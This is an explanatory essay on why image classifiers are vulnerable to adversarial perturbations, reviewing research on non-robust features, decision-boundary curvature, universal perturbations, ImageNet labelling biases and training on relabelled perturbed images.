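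To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to follow the weak features on the one image in twenty where the strong feature is wrong. An attacker who reverses the weak features of an ordinary image makes it statistically indistinguishable from those rare images, but now the weak features are misleading. A classifier with a 1% error rate is wrong on at most a fifth of the rare images, so it must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of the attacked ordinary images and misclassify them.

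The trade-off is a property of the distribution, so collecting more data doesn't remove it. In this model, adversarial perturbations also transfer between classifiers. Two classifiers trained on separate samples from the distribution will rely on the same weak features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

### What the example assumes about photographs

The high accuracy in this example depends largely on the features being independent. If every pair of weak features had a correlation of just 0.01 within each class, the errors would no longer cancel completely, and the standard deviation of the average couldn't fall below about 0.1 however many features there were. Accuracy would drop from 99.995% to 54%, and no other way of combining the features would do better. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are far more strongly correlated than that. A network could still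 find useful combinations, such as differences between pixels, in which the shared variation cancels, but the example can't show that photographs contain enough independent weak evidence for such combinations to matter.

The model is also built so that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, although people seem to be both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They add that a network may rely on brittle features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists. The second reply seems stronger to me because it doesn't depend on why people score lower.

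Handwritten digits allow a partial check of the model because a linear classifier can handle them. The same researchers trained one to separate 5s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small digit images. It classified 92.1% of the test images correctly, but only 15.0% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the model predicts, the classifier gave weight even to pixels that were very weakly linked to the label.

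Some of those links were probably accidents of the sample. A fair coin tossed $N$ times typically shows an imbalance of about $\sqrt{N}$ between heads and tails, and a pixel can match the labels in a finite training set by the same kind of luck. Cross-entropy rewards a lucky match just as it rewards a real one. The resulting weight doesn't help classify new images, so it is a blind spot. The same objective can therefore create both kinds of weakness in one classifier.

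### The linearity argument

The attack on the weak features makes many tiny changes that add up because they all push the score the same way. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* applies the same arithmetic to networks. The shift an attacker can cause in a linear score grows with the number of input dimensions, even though none of them changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that deep networks are nearly linear because designers prefer components that behave almost linearly, which make networks easier to train. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If so, the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear and takes one step, should work well. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it raised the error of a linear classifier separating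 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, it caused a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. It misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%. This is evidence against blaming the objective alone, because the form of the function clearly made a difference. But RBF units generalise poorly, and the more elaborate RBF models the researchers tried had high error even on their training images.

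The argument would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier for that task. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. Combining twelve networks with different random starts should have averaged out the quirks of individual training runs, but it barely helped. An attack on the whole group still produced a 91.1% error rate.

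Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. They computed every region that a straight line crosses between an image and its adversarial version, using networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The line crossed many regions, so the networks were not linear at that scale, and it typically crossed more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Adversarially trained networks, which are more robust, were also more linear, with up to five times fewer regions along such lines.

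These measurements are strong evidence against the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They are weaker evidence against the idea that many small changes can add up. Small changes can add up as long as the perturbation pushes the score in the right direction for most of the path, even if the strength of the push varies a lot.

### A linear classifier on ImageNet

Andrej Karpathy used a purely linear classifier instead of a deep network for a 2015 blog post, *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. It had 12.3 million weights, and he trained it on the 1.2 million ImageNet training images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Its top-1 accuracy was 3.0%, which is poor but thirty times better than chance. To make it label a photograph as a goldfish, he added a small multiple of the goldfish weights to the photograph. Because the classifier is linear, adding that pattern raises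 the goldfish score by the same amount on every photograph.

Karpathy's side experiments with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, bear more directly on the dispute. A strong penalty gave smooth weights, more resistance to fooling and an accuracy of 1.6%. A moderate penalty gave noisier weights and the best accuracy, 3.0%. With a very weak penalty, accuracy slipped to 2.8%, and nearly invisible changes produced wrong answers with 100% confidence. Moving from the strong penalty to the moderate one raised accuracy and reduced robustness, as the mismatch explanation predicts. Moving from the moderate penalty to the very weak one made the classifier more fragile without improving accuracy, as we would expect if it had blind spots. The accuracies are low and Karpathy didn't search the settings exhaustively, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

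### Where ImageNet's labels depart from vision

ImageNet's labels show what networks do with patterns that predict a label but have little to do with the named object. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) trace these patterns to how the dataset was collected. ImageNet's makers searched the web for a class name, showed the results to paid workers, and asked only whether each picture contained an object of that class. The workers were told to ignore other objects and didn't know what the other classes were. The label therefore reflects the search query more than a considered judgement about the picture.

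Many of the distinctions between ImageNet classes are also very fine. The dataset has 24 breeds of terrier, and in their 2018 experiments Tsipras and colleagues merged 118 of its 1,000 classes into a single class, "Dog". Training a classifier to tell so many breeds apart plausibly rewards using details of coat and face that most people would overlook.

In a sample of 10,000 ImageNet validation images, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) found that 2,156 showed objects from at least two classes. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. Networks still gave the official label much more often than they would have by choosing among the objects at random. For example, a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet, often appears with a military uniform, but photographs labelled "military uniform" seldom include the helmet. A network that detects both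 is therefore most likely to match the label by answering "pickelhaube", even if the uniform fills the picture.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, compared networks with an imaginary judge who knows every correct label for a photograph and picks one at random. For the class "desktop computer", the judge would match ImageNet's label only 29.9% of the time, because 87% of those images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Two of the best networks matched ImageNet's label 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in its labelling. This is good evidence that training rewards whatever predicts the label, but the networks could be using visible cues, such as how the photographer framed the scene, so it isn't evidence about invisible patterns.

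The most thorough relabelling so far is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They judged about 12% of the validation labels incorrect, found several valid labels on 33.3% of the images, and found no object from any ImageNet class on 3.8%. On images with at least one valid class, EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, matched about 43,940 of the original labels. At most 42,570 of those matches can come from images where the annotators accepted the original label. On the other 4,150 images, where they rejected it, EVA-02 must therefore have given the rejected label at least about a third of the time. It may have learned the habits of the labelling process, or it may have confused the same lookalike species as the original workers.

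The same study cut out each annotated object and classified it without its surroundings. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on these tight crops, while that of Gemma 4, a general model for text and images, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Many of the crops were tiny, which exaggerates the effect. Widening the crops as far as possible without including another object reduced the losses to 13.6 percentage points for EVA-02 and 9.6 for Gemma 4. Classifiers trained on ImageNet seem to depend on context, but less than the tight-crop results suggest.

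A classifier can also use texture to predict a label without relying on the object's shape. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture indicate different classes. Volkov and colleagues tagged 410 single-label images as renditions, such as toys and drawings, which often keep an object's outline but lose its natural surface. Compared with all single-label images, accuracy on renditions was 9.8 points lower for EfficientNetV2 and 4.2 points lower for EVA-02, both trained on ImageNet's labels. For three models that handle both text and images, the drop was between 1.3 and 2.3 points. These results fit a reliance on texture that varies with training, but the study didn't measure shape bias, and drawings and toys differ from photographs in other ways too.

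Faulty and ambiguous labels can't be the main source of the vulnerability. Volkov and colleagues found 28,685 validation images with exactly one valid label that matched the original. The weakest universal perturbation in the 2016 experiments changed the network's answer on about 38,900 of the same 50,000 validation images. Even if it changed the answer on all 21,315 of the other images, it must have done so on more than 17,500 of the unambiguous, correctly labeled ones.

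### Ten coarse classes are enough

Classifiers with a few plainly different classes are also vulnerable, which suggests that ImageNet's dog breeds and crowded scenes are not the cause. MNIST has ten digits, and CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. In 2018 experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 92.2% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 1.0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255, and to zero at 8 levels. A standard MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 29.5% when each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, and to 0.05% when it could change by up to a fifth.

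If the mismatch explanation is right, it must therefore apply to training for accuracy alone on any dataset with faint predictive patterns, not just ImageNet. ImageNet's fine distinctions might still make the problem worse, but these figures can't show whether they do, because the datasets also differ in image size, contrast and the networks researchers use for them.

The broader claim, that the training objective makes classifiers vulnerable, has more alternative explanations to rule out. Classifiers for digits, small photographs and ImageNet share an objective, but they are also all trained by gradient descent, built from nearly linear components and given high-dimensional inputs. Any of these could contribute to the vulnerability, and comparing datasets can't show which ones do.

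## Evidence that universal perturbations use the directions that classify images

The mismatch explanation can be right only if attacks use the same pixel patterns that the network uses to classify ordinary photographs. Each pattern of pixel changes is a direction in image space. In 2018, Jetley and colleagues used a method based on the curvature of decision boundaries to test whether the directions that make a network vulnerable also make it accurate.

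### What boundary curvature means

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images that get the same logit for both. Suppose the boundary nearest to a photograph of a dog is the one with "wolf". The smallest adversarial perturbation leads straight to it. If the boundary is flat, a perturbation parallel to it never reaches it. If the boundary curves toward the photograph, a perturbation in that sideways direction can reach it too, and the boundary has positive curvature in that direction. If it curves away, the curvature is negative.

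In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard measure how much the decision boundary bends. They fit the largest ball that touches the boundary while staying inside one class's region, and define curvature as one divided by the ball's radius.

A circle shows how much curvature helps an attacker. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius $R$ and the photograph is inside it, one unit from the nearest point. The sideways distance to the boundary is then

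$$\sqrt{R^2 - (R-1)^2} = \sqrt{2R - 1}.$$

Even for a gently curved boundary with $R = 50$, this is just under 10 units. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation in a random direction in CaffeNet's image space would have to be about 393 units long.

The nearest boundary lies in a different direction for each photograph. But if the boundaries around most photographs curve toward them along the same sideways direction, a single pattern can cross them all. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this idea into a theorem. Take the smallest image-specific perturbation as the unit of length, and suppose that in nearly every direction of some $m$-dimensional subspace, the boundary around nearly every image has positive curvature of at least $\kappa$. Then some pattern $v$ with

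$$\lVert v \rVert_2 \le \kappa^{-1/2} + \kappa^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

changes the label on all but roughly a share $\delta$ of images. The first term corresponds to the sideways distance in the circle example. The second is a margin for photographs whose nearest boundary lies partly in the direction opposite to $v$, and it shrinks as the subspace gains dimensions.

The same researchers also found that if the boundaries are flat and their normals (the directions straight toward the boundary) lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation exists with length proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. This bound works well for linear classifiers, whose normals span fewer dimensions than there are classes. The normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions, so the bound is too loose to explain why universal perturbations are so short.

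To test the role of curvature, they moved each of 100 CIFAR-10 training images to its nearest boundary and found the directions with the highest average curvature. They then added random mixtures of these directions to new images, at a fifth of the length at which random noise changes most images' labels. The mixtures changed the labels that LeNet, a small convolutional network, gave to nearly 85% of the images. The original algorithm for universal perturbations did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images, and random mixtures of the boundary normals did worse.

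The original algorithm doesn't use curvature, yet the patterns it found for LeNet and CaffeNet also lay along directions of strong positive curvature, while random directions were almost flat. The most curved directions for LeNet partly matched those for Network-in-Network, another CIFAR-10 classifier, which may help explain why the patterns transfer between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the way to make classifiers robust was to suppress the shared directions, possibly by adding a penalty to the training objective.

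Directions with positive curvature are uncommon. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), much the same group reported that boundaries near natural images are biased toward negative curvature. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues found the same bias in conventionally trained CIFAR-10 networks, using a formula that they say corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. Every boundary point they measured had both positive and negative curvature. Curvature was more extreme in the subspaces that attacks use than in random ones, and it was lower in adversarially trained networks, so curvature was still linked to vulnerability under the new formula.

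Shared directions can also be found without measuring the boundary. Khrulkov and Oseledets, in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), looked for the directions that a network's internal layers amplify most. With as few as 16 images, they built a pattern with a 56% fooling rate. Some patterns built for one network fooled another network more often than the pattern built for that other network did.

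### Directions that raise the score of one class

Vulnerable directions could still be separate from the ones that classify photographs. To find out, Jetley and colleagues linked the curved directions to particular classes. For each class, such as "frog", their method works as follows:

1. Take the images that the network assigns to other classes.
2. Use DeepFool to move each image to the boundary with "frog".
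3. At that point, compute the Hessian of the frog logit minus the logit of the image's original class. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which records how the slope of a function changes from place to place.
4. Average the Hessians over all the images, which keeps the bends they share and lets the others cancel.
5. Compute the eigenvectors of the average. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the amount and sign of the bend along it.

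Moving an image along the most positively curved direction for a class raised that class's logit until it overtook all the others, whatever the image showed. One of the frog directions for Network-in-Network is a faint diamond-shaped striping, and adding it to a picture of a deer makes the network classify the picture as a frog. Negatively curved directions had the opposite effect and moved pictures of frogs out of the frog class. Flat directions had no effect on the logits over a wide range.

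When the researchers plotted the frog logit against the strength of the pattern, the curves for different images had almost the same shape but started at different heights. If $x_d$ is the amount of the pattern already in an image and $x_\perp$ is everything else, then approximately

$$F_{\text{frog}}(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_\perp).$$

The network adds the striping's contribution to that of the rest of the picture, and the two interact little. This is why a fixed pattern can work on so many photographs, and it would also explain the dominant labels in the GoogLeNet experiments.

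Subtracting the pattern usually had nearly the same effect as adding it. Jetley and colleagues suggest this is because natural images with the same label often have opposite contrast. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful detector has to ignore the sign of the contrast. Networks trained on MNIST, in which the contrast never reverses, may lack this symmetry.

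These curvature measurements are approximate. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so strictly its curvature is either zero or undefined. The researchers estimated the curvature from differences between gradients at nearby points, which in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary. They also omitted a step that restricts the Hessian to directions along the boundary. Paiton and colleagues avoided the first problem by using networks with smooth units.

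### Accuracy with most directions removed

If the network classifies photographs by the curved directions, it should still classify them correctly when only their components along those directions remain. Jetley and colleagues tested this by projecting images onto subspaces, which keeps an image's components along some directions and deletes the rest. They kept the most positively curved directions for each class, the most negatively curved, both, or the flattest, and measured accuracy as they added more directions of each kind.

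For networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes), a fairly small number of highly curved directions often recovered most of the accuracy. Directions of positive and negative curvature worked about equally well, while the flattest directions were much less useful. Accuracy on training and test images was nearly the same along the most curved directions, and a gap appeared only when less curved directions were added. The reliance on the curved directions therefore isn't ordinary overfitting, which would have produced a gap even along the most curved directions.

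The researchers also projected adversarial perturbations onto the same subspaces. Perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the original universal algorithm all had much of their length in the subspaces most useful for classification.

The full Hessian method was too demanding for ImageNet networks, so the researchers stacked DeepFool perturbations for many images into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, the directions that these perturbations share most. On the smaller datasets, this gave much the same accuracy curves as the Hessian method. Their ImageNet evidence therefore comes from the directions of attacks rather than from measured curvature.

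Finally, they confined DeepFool to each subspace by projecting the gradient at every step, so that it searched for the shortest perturbation within that subspace. The perturbations were short in subspaces that supported accurate classification and long in the others. They concluded that accuracy and vulnerability have the same source, and that suppressing the network's response to these directions must reduce accuracy.

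### A blind spot can pass the same tests

Part of this result would hold for almost any function. If a network barely responds to a direction, neither deleting that direction from a photograph nor attacking along it can change the network's output much. The experiments rank directions by how strongly the network responds to them, so they never isolate a direction that strongly affects the output but carries no information about the label.

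An example with two pixels shows how a blind spot could go unnoticed. Suppose the first pixel is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats, the second is 0 in every real photograph, and training has produced the score

$$s = x_1 + 10x_2.$$

The weight of 10 makes the classifier vulnerable without helping it classify the photographs. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, and almost all of it changes the second pixel. Yet projecting the photographs onto its direction leaves every score unchanged, so accuracy stays at 100%. An attack confined to the perpendicular direction never succeeds. The classifier therefore passes both the projection test and the confined attack test, even though setting the second weight to zero would make it ten times as robust without any loss of accuracy.

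Some evidence suggests that real networks differ from the example, in which only a tenth of a photograph's length lies along the vulnerable direction. On MNIST and the CIFAR datasets, Jetley and colleagues found that attacks confined to a subspace became shorter as the subspace contained more of the image. They were shortest when a person could recognise the object in the image's projection onto the subspace. This is partly automatic, because a larger subspace contains more of the image and also gives the attack more room. Still, it suggests that the vulnerable subspaces contain real image content, although each has many dimensions and some of those could be blind spots.

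Even a perfect overlap between the two sets of directions would not show what causes the vulnerability. Any classifier responds to the evidence it uses, and an attacker can always manipulate that evidence. A classifier that recognised dogs only by shape would make mistakes if someone changed the shape. We still need to explain why such small changes are enough to cause mistakes. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected boundary distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. This is evidence against architecture as the main cause, at least for the two network designs they compared. However, their alternative method was adversarial training, which changes both the training images and the training goal.

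### The resampling test

If removing vulnerable directions reduces accuracy, defences that discard part of the image should reduce it too. Jetley and colleagues tested one such defence on AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 ImageNet result, with 2,000 ImageNet test images. It removes fine detail by shrinking each image and enlarging it again before the network receives it. They computed the DeepFool perturbations on the network without this step. They also multiplied the perturbations by factors of up to ten, which still left them very small compared with the images.

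The table gives, in per cent, accuracy on unperturbed images and the fooling rate at several multiples of the original perturbation. "Length left" is the average $\ell_2$ length of the unmultiplied perturbation after resampling.

| Pixels per side | Length left | Accuracy | Fooling rate, ×1 | ×2 | ×5 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 64.0 | 57.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
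| 200 | 53.2 | 55.80 | 32.75 | 77.25 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 46.9 | 53.50 | 35.55 | 58.35 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 120 | 41.9 | 51.75 | 36.15 | 49.80 | 82.95 | 92.90 |
| 100 | 38.0 | 48.10 | 41.65 | 49.25 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

Reducing the images to 200 pixels per side lowers accuracy by about two points and stops two-thirds of the attacks. But DeepFool perturbations are easy to disrupt because they are designed to go only just past the decision boundary. Resampling to 200 pixels removes 17% of their length, which is often enough to leave them short of it. Doubling the perturbation raises the fooling rate to 77.25%.

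At 100 pixels, accuracy falls from 57.75% to 48.10% and the fooling rate falls to 41.65%. Perturbations ten times as long, with an average length of 640 before resampling, bring the fooling rate back up to 88.30%. The extra length alone doesn't explain the higher fooling rate, because random noise more than three times that long changed only 10% of labels on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet.

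An attacker who knows about the resampling doesn't need such long perturbations. The researchers reran DeepFool within the directions that survive the reduction and found shorter perturbations that worked as well as before. The network had lost some useful detail but was still vulnerable along the directions it continued to use.

Accuracy fell with each further reduction, so the discarded detail must have been helping the network. Resampling to 100 pixels removed only 3% of the images' average length but 41% of the perturbations' length. The perturbations were therefore concentrated in fine detail that makes up very little of the image. Discarding that detail made AlexNet more robust but lowered its accuracy by nearly ten points.

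A different network might lose less accuracy. AlexNet was trained on photographs with all their detail, so part of the loss may come from its unfamiliarity with blurred images. Resampling also removes all fine detail, including both the informative parts and any blind spots. In the two-pixel example, deleting both pixels would destroy the accuracy, even though deleting only the second would not reduce it.

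Other defences show a similar trade-off. Jetley and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues made a network more robust but less accurate by switching off the internal activations that change most under attack. Paiton and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. The adversarially trained one had flatter boundaries but was less accurate (90.83%, compared with 95.25%).

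### Universal perturbations as features

Chaoning Zhang, Philipp Benz and colleagues approached the question without using decision boundaries. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, they ran the photograph, the perturbation and the sum of the two through the network separately. Each run gives a list of 1,000 logits. They then used the Pearson correlation coefficient,

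$$\rho(X,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(X,Y)}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y},$$

to measure how closely the logits of the sum followed those of the photograph and those of the perturbation. A value of 1 means that one list is a scaled-up and shifted copy of the other, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

To check the measure, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and classified the results with VGG-19. In 445 cases, the predicted class matched the prediction for one of the two photographs, and 96% of the time that photograph was the one with the higher correlation.

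*Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images* gives results for three photographs, each on a different network. Each cell in the table lists first the sum's correlation with the photograph, then its correlation with the added pattern.

| Added pattern | Lorikeet, VGG-19 | Space shuttle, ResNet-152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
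| Untargeted universal | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Targeted universal | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Untargeted image-specific | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Targeted image-specific | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |

When a universal perturbation is added to a photograph, the logits of the sum mostly follow those of the perturbation, even though a person sees only the photograph. Benz, Zhang and colleagues summarise this in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features* by saying that universal perturbations are features and images behave like noise to them. The logits of image-specific perturbations correlate much more weakly with those of the sum, apparently because these perturbations work only in combination with one particular photograph.

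One very large logit that appears in two lists can produce a high correlation by itself, which could inflate the results for targeted perturbations. This is less likely to explain the correlations of 0.62 to 0.84 for untargeted perturbations, because the networks' confidence there was only 6% to 16%, so no single logit was far larger than the rest.

Some photographs resist universal perturbations. When the researchers added a targeted universal perturbation to a picture of a pineapple, the picture kept its label with 99.9% confidence, and the logits for the original picture had a correlation of 0.85 with those for the sum. The same pineapple also dominated when they added a photograph of a jeep to it. A universal perturbation seems to compete with the contents of a photograph much as a second photograph would.

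"Feature" here means only something the network responds to consistently, so the blind spot in the two-pixel example would count as one. High correlations therefore support the idea that universal perturbations act independently of the image, but they don't show that the patterns predict labels in real photographs.

### Patterns built from unrelated photographs

If photographs are only background noise to a universal perturbation, it shouldn't matter which photographs an attacker uses to compute one. Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested this with three other collections: COCO and VOC, which show everyday objects, and Places365, which shows scenes. They computed each perturbation to raise the average logit of a chosen class, such as "sea lion", over batches of 32 photographs, and kept every pixel change within 10 brightness levels. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test images on which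 the attacks succeeded, averaged over eight target classes.

| Photographs used | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 48.6 | 59.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| COCO | 47.2 | 59.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 65.7 |
| VOC | 46.9 | 58.9 | 74.7 | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Places365 | 42.6 | 60.0 | 73.4 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The choice of collection made little difference, so the information about sea lions must come mainly from the network. The researchers also report that the finished patterns contain shapes that look like parts of sea lions.

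Random noise can't replace the photographs used to compute the pattern, however, because the background has to resemble the images the pattern will later be added to. When the researchers used plain white images instead, VGG-19 classified the resulting pattern as a sea lion when it was shown by itself, but the pattern moved only 0.1% of photographs to that class. With random noise as the background, the success rate was zero, and VGG-19 classified the pattern itself as a zebra.

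The amount of data also mattered. With 10 photographs, the success rate on VGG-16 was 66.0% if they came from ImageNet but 0.7% if they came from Places365. With 1,000, the rates were almost equal, at 81.6% and 81.7%.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues argue that their results make boundary curvature unnecessary as an explanation. Their method doesn't use curvature, yet its fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 76.8% with unrelated photographs from COCO, compared with 28.2% for the original algorithm with substitute photographs. This shows that an attacker doesn't need to measure curvature, but the resulting patterns may still follow curved directions, since the original algorithm also found those directions without looking for them. A pattern that raises the sea lion logit on every photograph could easily be one of the class directions that Jetley and colleagues describe.

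The transfer results are harder to reconcile with the mismatch explanation. The researchers tested their sea lion patterns on networks other than the ones they were computed for. Leaving aside the two closely related VGG networks, between 35% and 60% of labels changed, but at most 1.6% of images were classified as sea lions. A pattern computed for ResNet-152 made that network classify 70.2% of images as sea lions, compared with 0.07% for GoogLeNet. Much of what makes the pattern look like a sea lion therefore seems to be specific to one network or family of networks, because general evidence for sea lions should often work on other networks trained on the same labelled photographs. These experiments can't show whether the networks learned different but equally valid cues or the patterns combine real cues with quirks of one network.

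### Whether the result extends to transformers

All these curvature, projection and correlation experiments used convolutional networks. The best evidence about transformers is indirect. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues fooled convolutional networks with patterns computed on vision transformers, so the two designs must share some vulnerable directions. But these results are untargeted fooling rates, and the sea lion experiments show that a pattern can change many of another network's labels without changing them to the intended class.

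A closer test would repeat the projection experiment on a transformer. It would find the model's most vulnerable shared directions and check whether photographs reduced to those directions keep their labels. Curvature would be easier to define for a transformer because standard vision transformers use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The test would still have the weakness shown by the two-pixel example unless it also measured how much ordinary photographs of different classes vary along each direction.

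## Whether the perturbations contain information that predicts real labels

The projection and correlation experiments measured how strongly a network responds to a pattern, which doesn't show whether the pattern predicts real labels or the network responds to it in error. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this more directly. They trained a new network on mislabeled images, in which only an adversarial perturbation linked each image to its new label, and then tested it on ordinary photographs. If perturbations contain only one network's errors, the new network should do no better than chance.

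### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

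A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of perturbations within the norm bound, and inf is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but the attacker can push the second average below zero, which reverses the feature's correlation with the label.

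Some blind spots meet this definition. In the two-pixel example, the score was $x_1 + 10x_2$ and the second pixel was 0 in every real photograph. The score is useful because $x_1$ predicts the label. It also counts as non-robust, because a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower a dog's score from 1 to about $-1$, but nearly all of that drop comes from the second pixel, which doesn't predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes such mixtures and rely on their experiments to rule them out.

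The same weights can also be the best choice. Suppose the first pixel averages $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation is normal and independent, either pixel alone identifies the animal 84% of the time. The best combination is again $x_1 + 10x_2$, which is right 92% of the time. An attacker can still reverse the second pixel with a small change, but the pixel now helps identify the animal. The classifier is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the data.

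Ilyas and colleagues analysed datasets of this second kind, in which each class has a normal distribution with mean $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so it gives extra weight to directions in which images vary little. An attacker limited by $\ell_2$ length can move an image equally far in any direction, and therefore gains most by moving it along these low-variance directions. For a fixed total variance, the vulnerability is lowest when the images vary equally in all directions. Adversarial training on this data acts as if the low-variance directions were noisier than they are, which lowers their weights.

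### Training on relabelled images

The main experiment has five steps:

1. Train a standard network on the original images and labels.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image.
3. Use targeted PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as $t$.
4. Keep the perturbed image, but replace its label with $t$.
5. Train a new network on these images alone and test it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

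To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target labels in two ways. Random relabelling draws each one at random, so the visible object doesn't predict it. Fixed relabelling replaces each class with the next one on the list. The visible object then predicts the target label perfectly during training, but a network that learns this rule will be wrong on the test images.

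They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbations had $\ell_2$ lengths of at most 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. A perturbation of the maximum length, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel value by roughly two levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The table gives percentage accuracy on unmodified test images.

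| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random relabelling | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned a good deal about real frogs and ships from images labelled as something else. Their accuracy was similar on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, at 55% after random relabelling and 44% after fixed relabelling.

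The Restricted ImageNet results warrant more caution. Dogs make up 118 of its 203 original classes, so if the test images follow those proportions, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score 58%. Training on either relabelled set would not lead a network to do that, but the 64.4% accuracy is less impressive than a comparison with the one-in-nine chance rate suggests.

Two earlier examples show how fixed relabelling can expose a blind spot. In the weak-feature dataset, each of 150,528 features had a mean of $0.01y$, and one strong feature matched the label 95% of the time. If we shift every feature by 0.02 toward the opposite class and swap the labels, the weak features correlate with the new labels, while the strong feature still correlates with the old ones. A new linear classifier trained on this data with one gradient step from zero therefore gives the weak features weights with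 the correct sign and the strong feature a weight with the wrong sign. On untouched images, the weak features outweigh the strong one, and accuracy is about 99.99%.

The two-pixel classifier with the blind spot gives the opposite result. The new classifier learns the first pixel backwards, and the second pixel can't correct the mistake because it is 0 in every real photograph, so accuracy is 0%. The 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore strong evidence that the perturbations changed something that predicts real labels.

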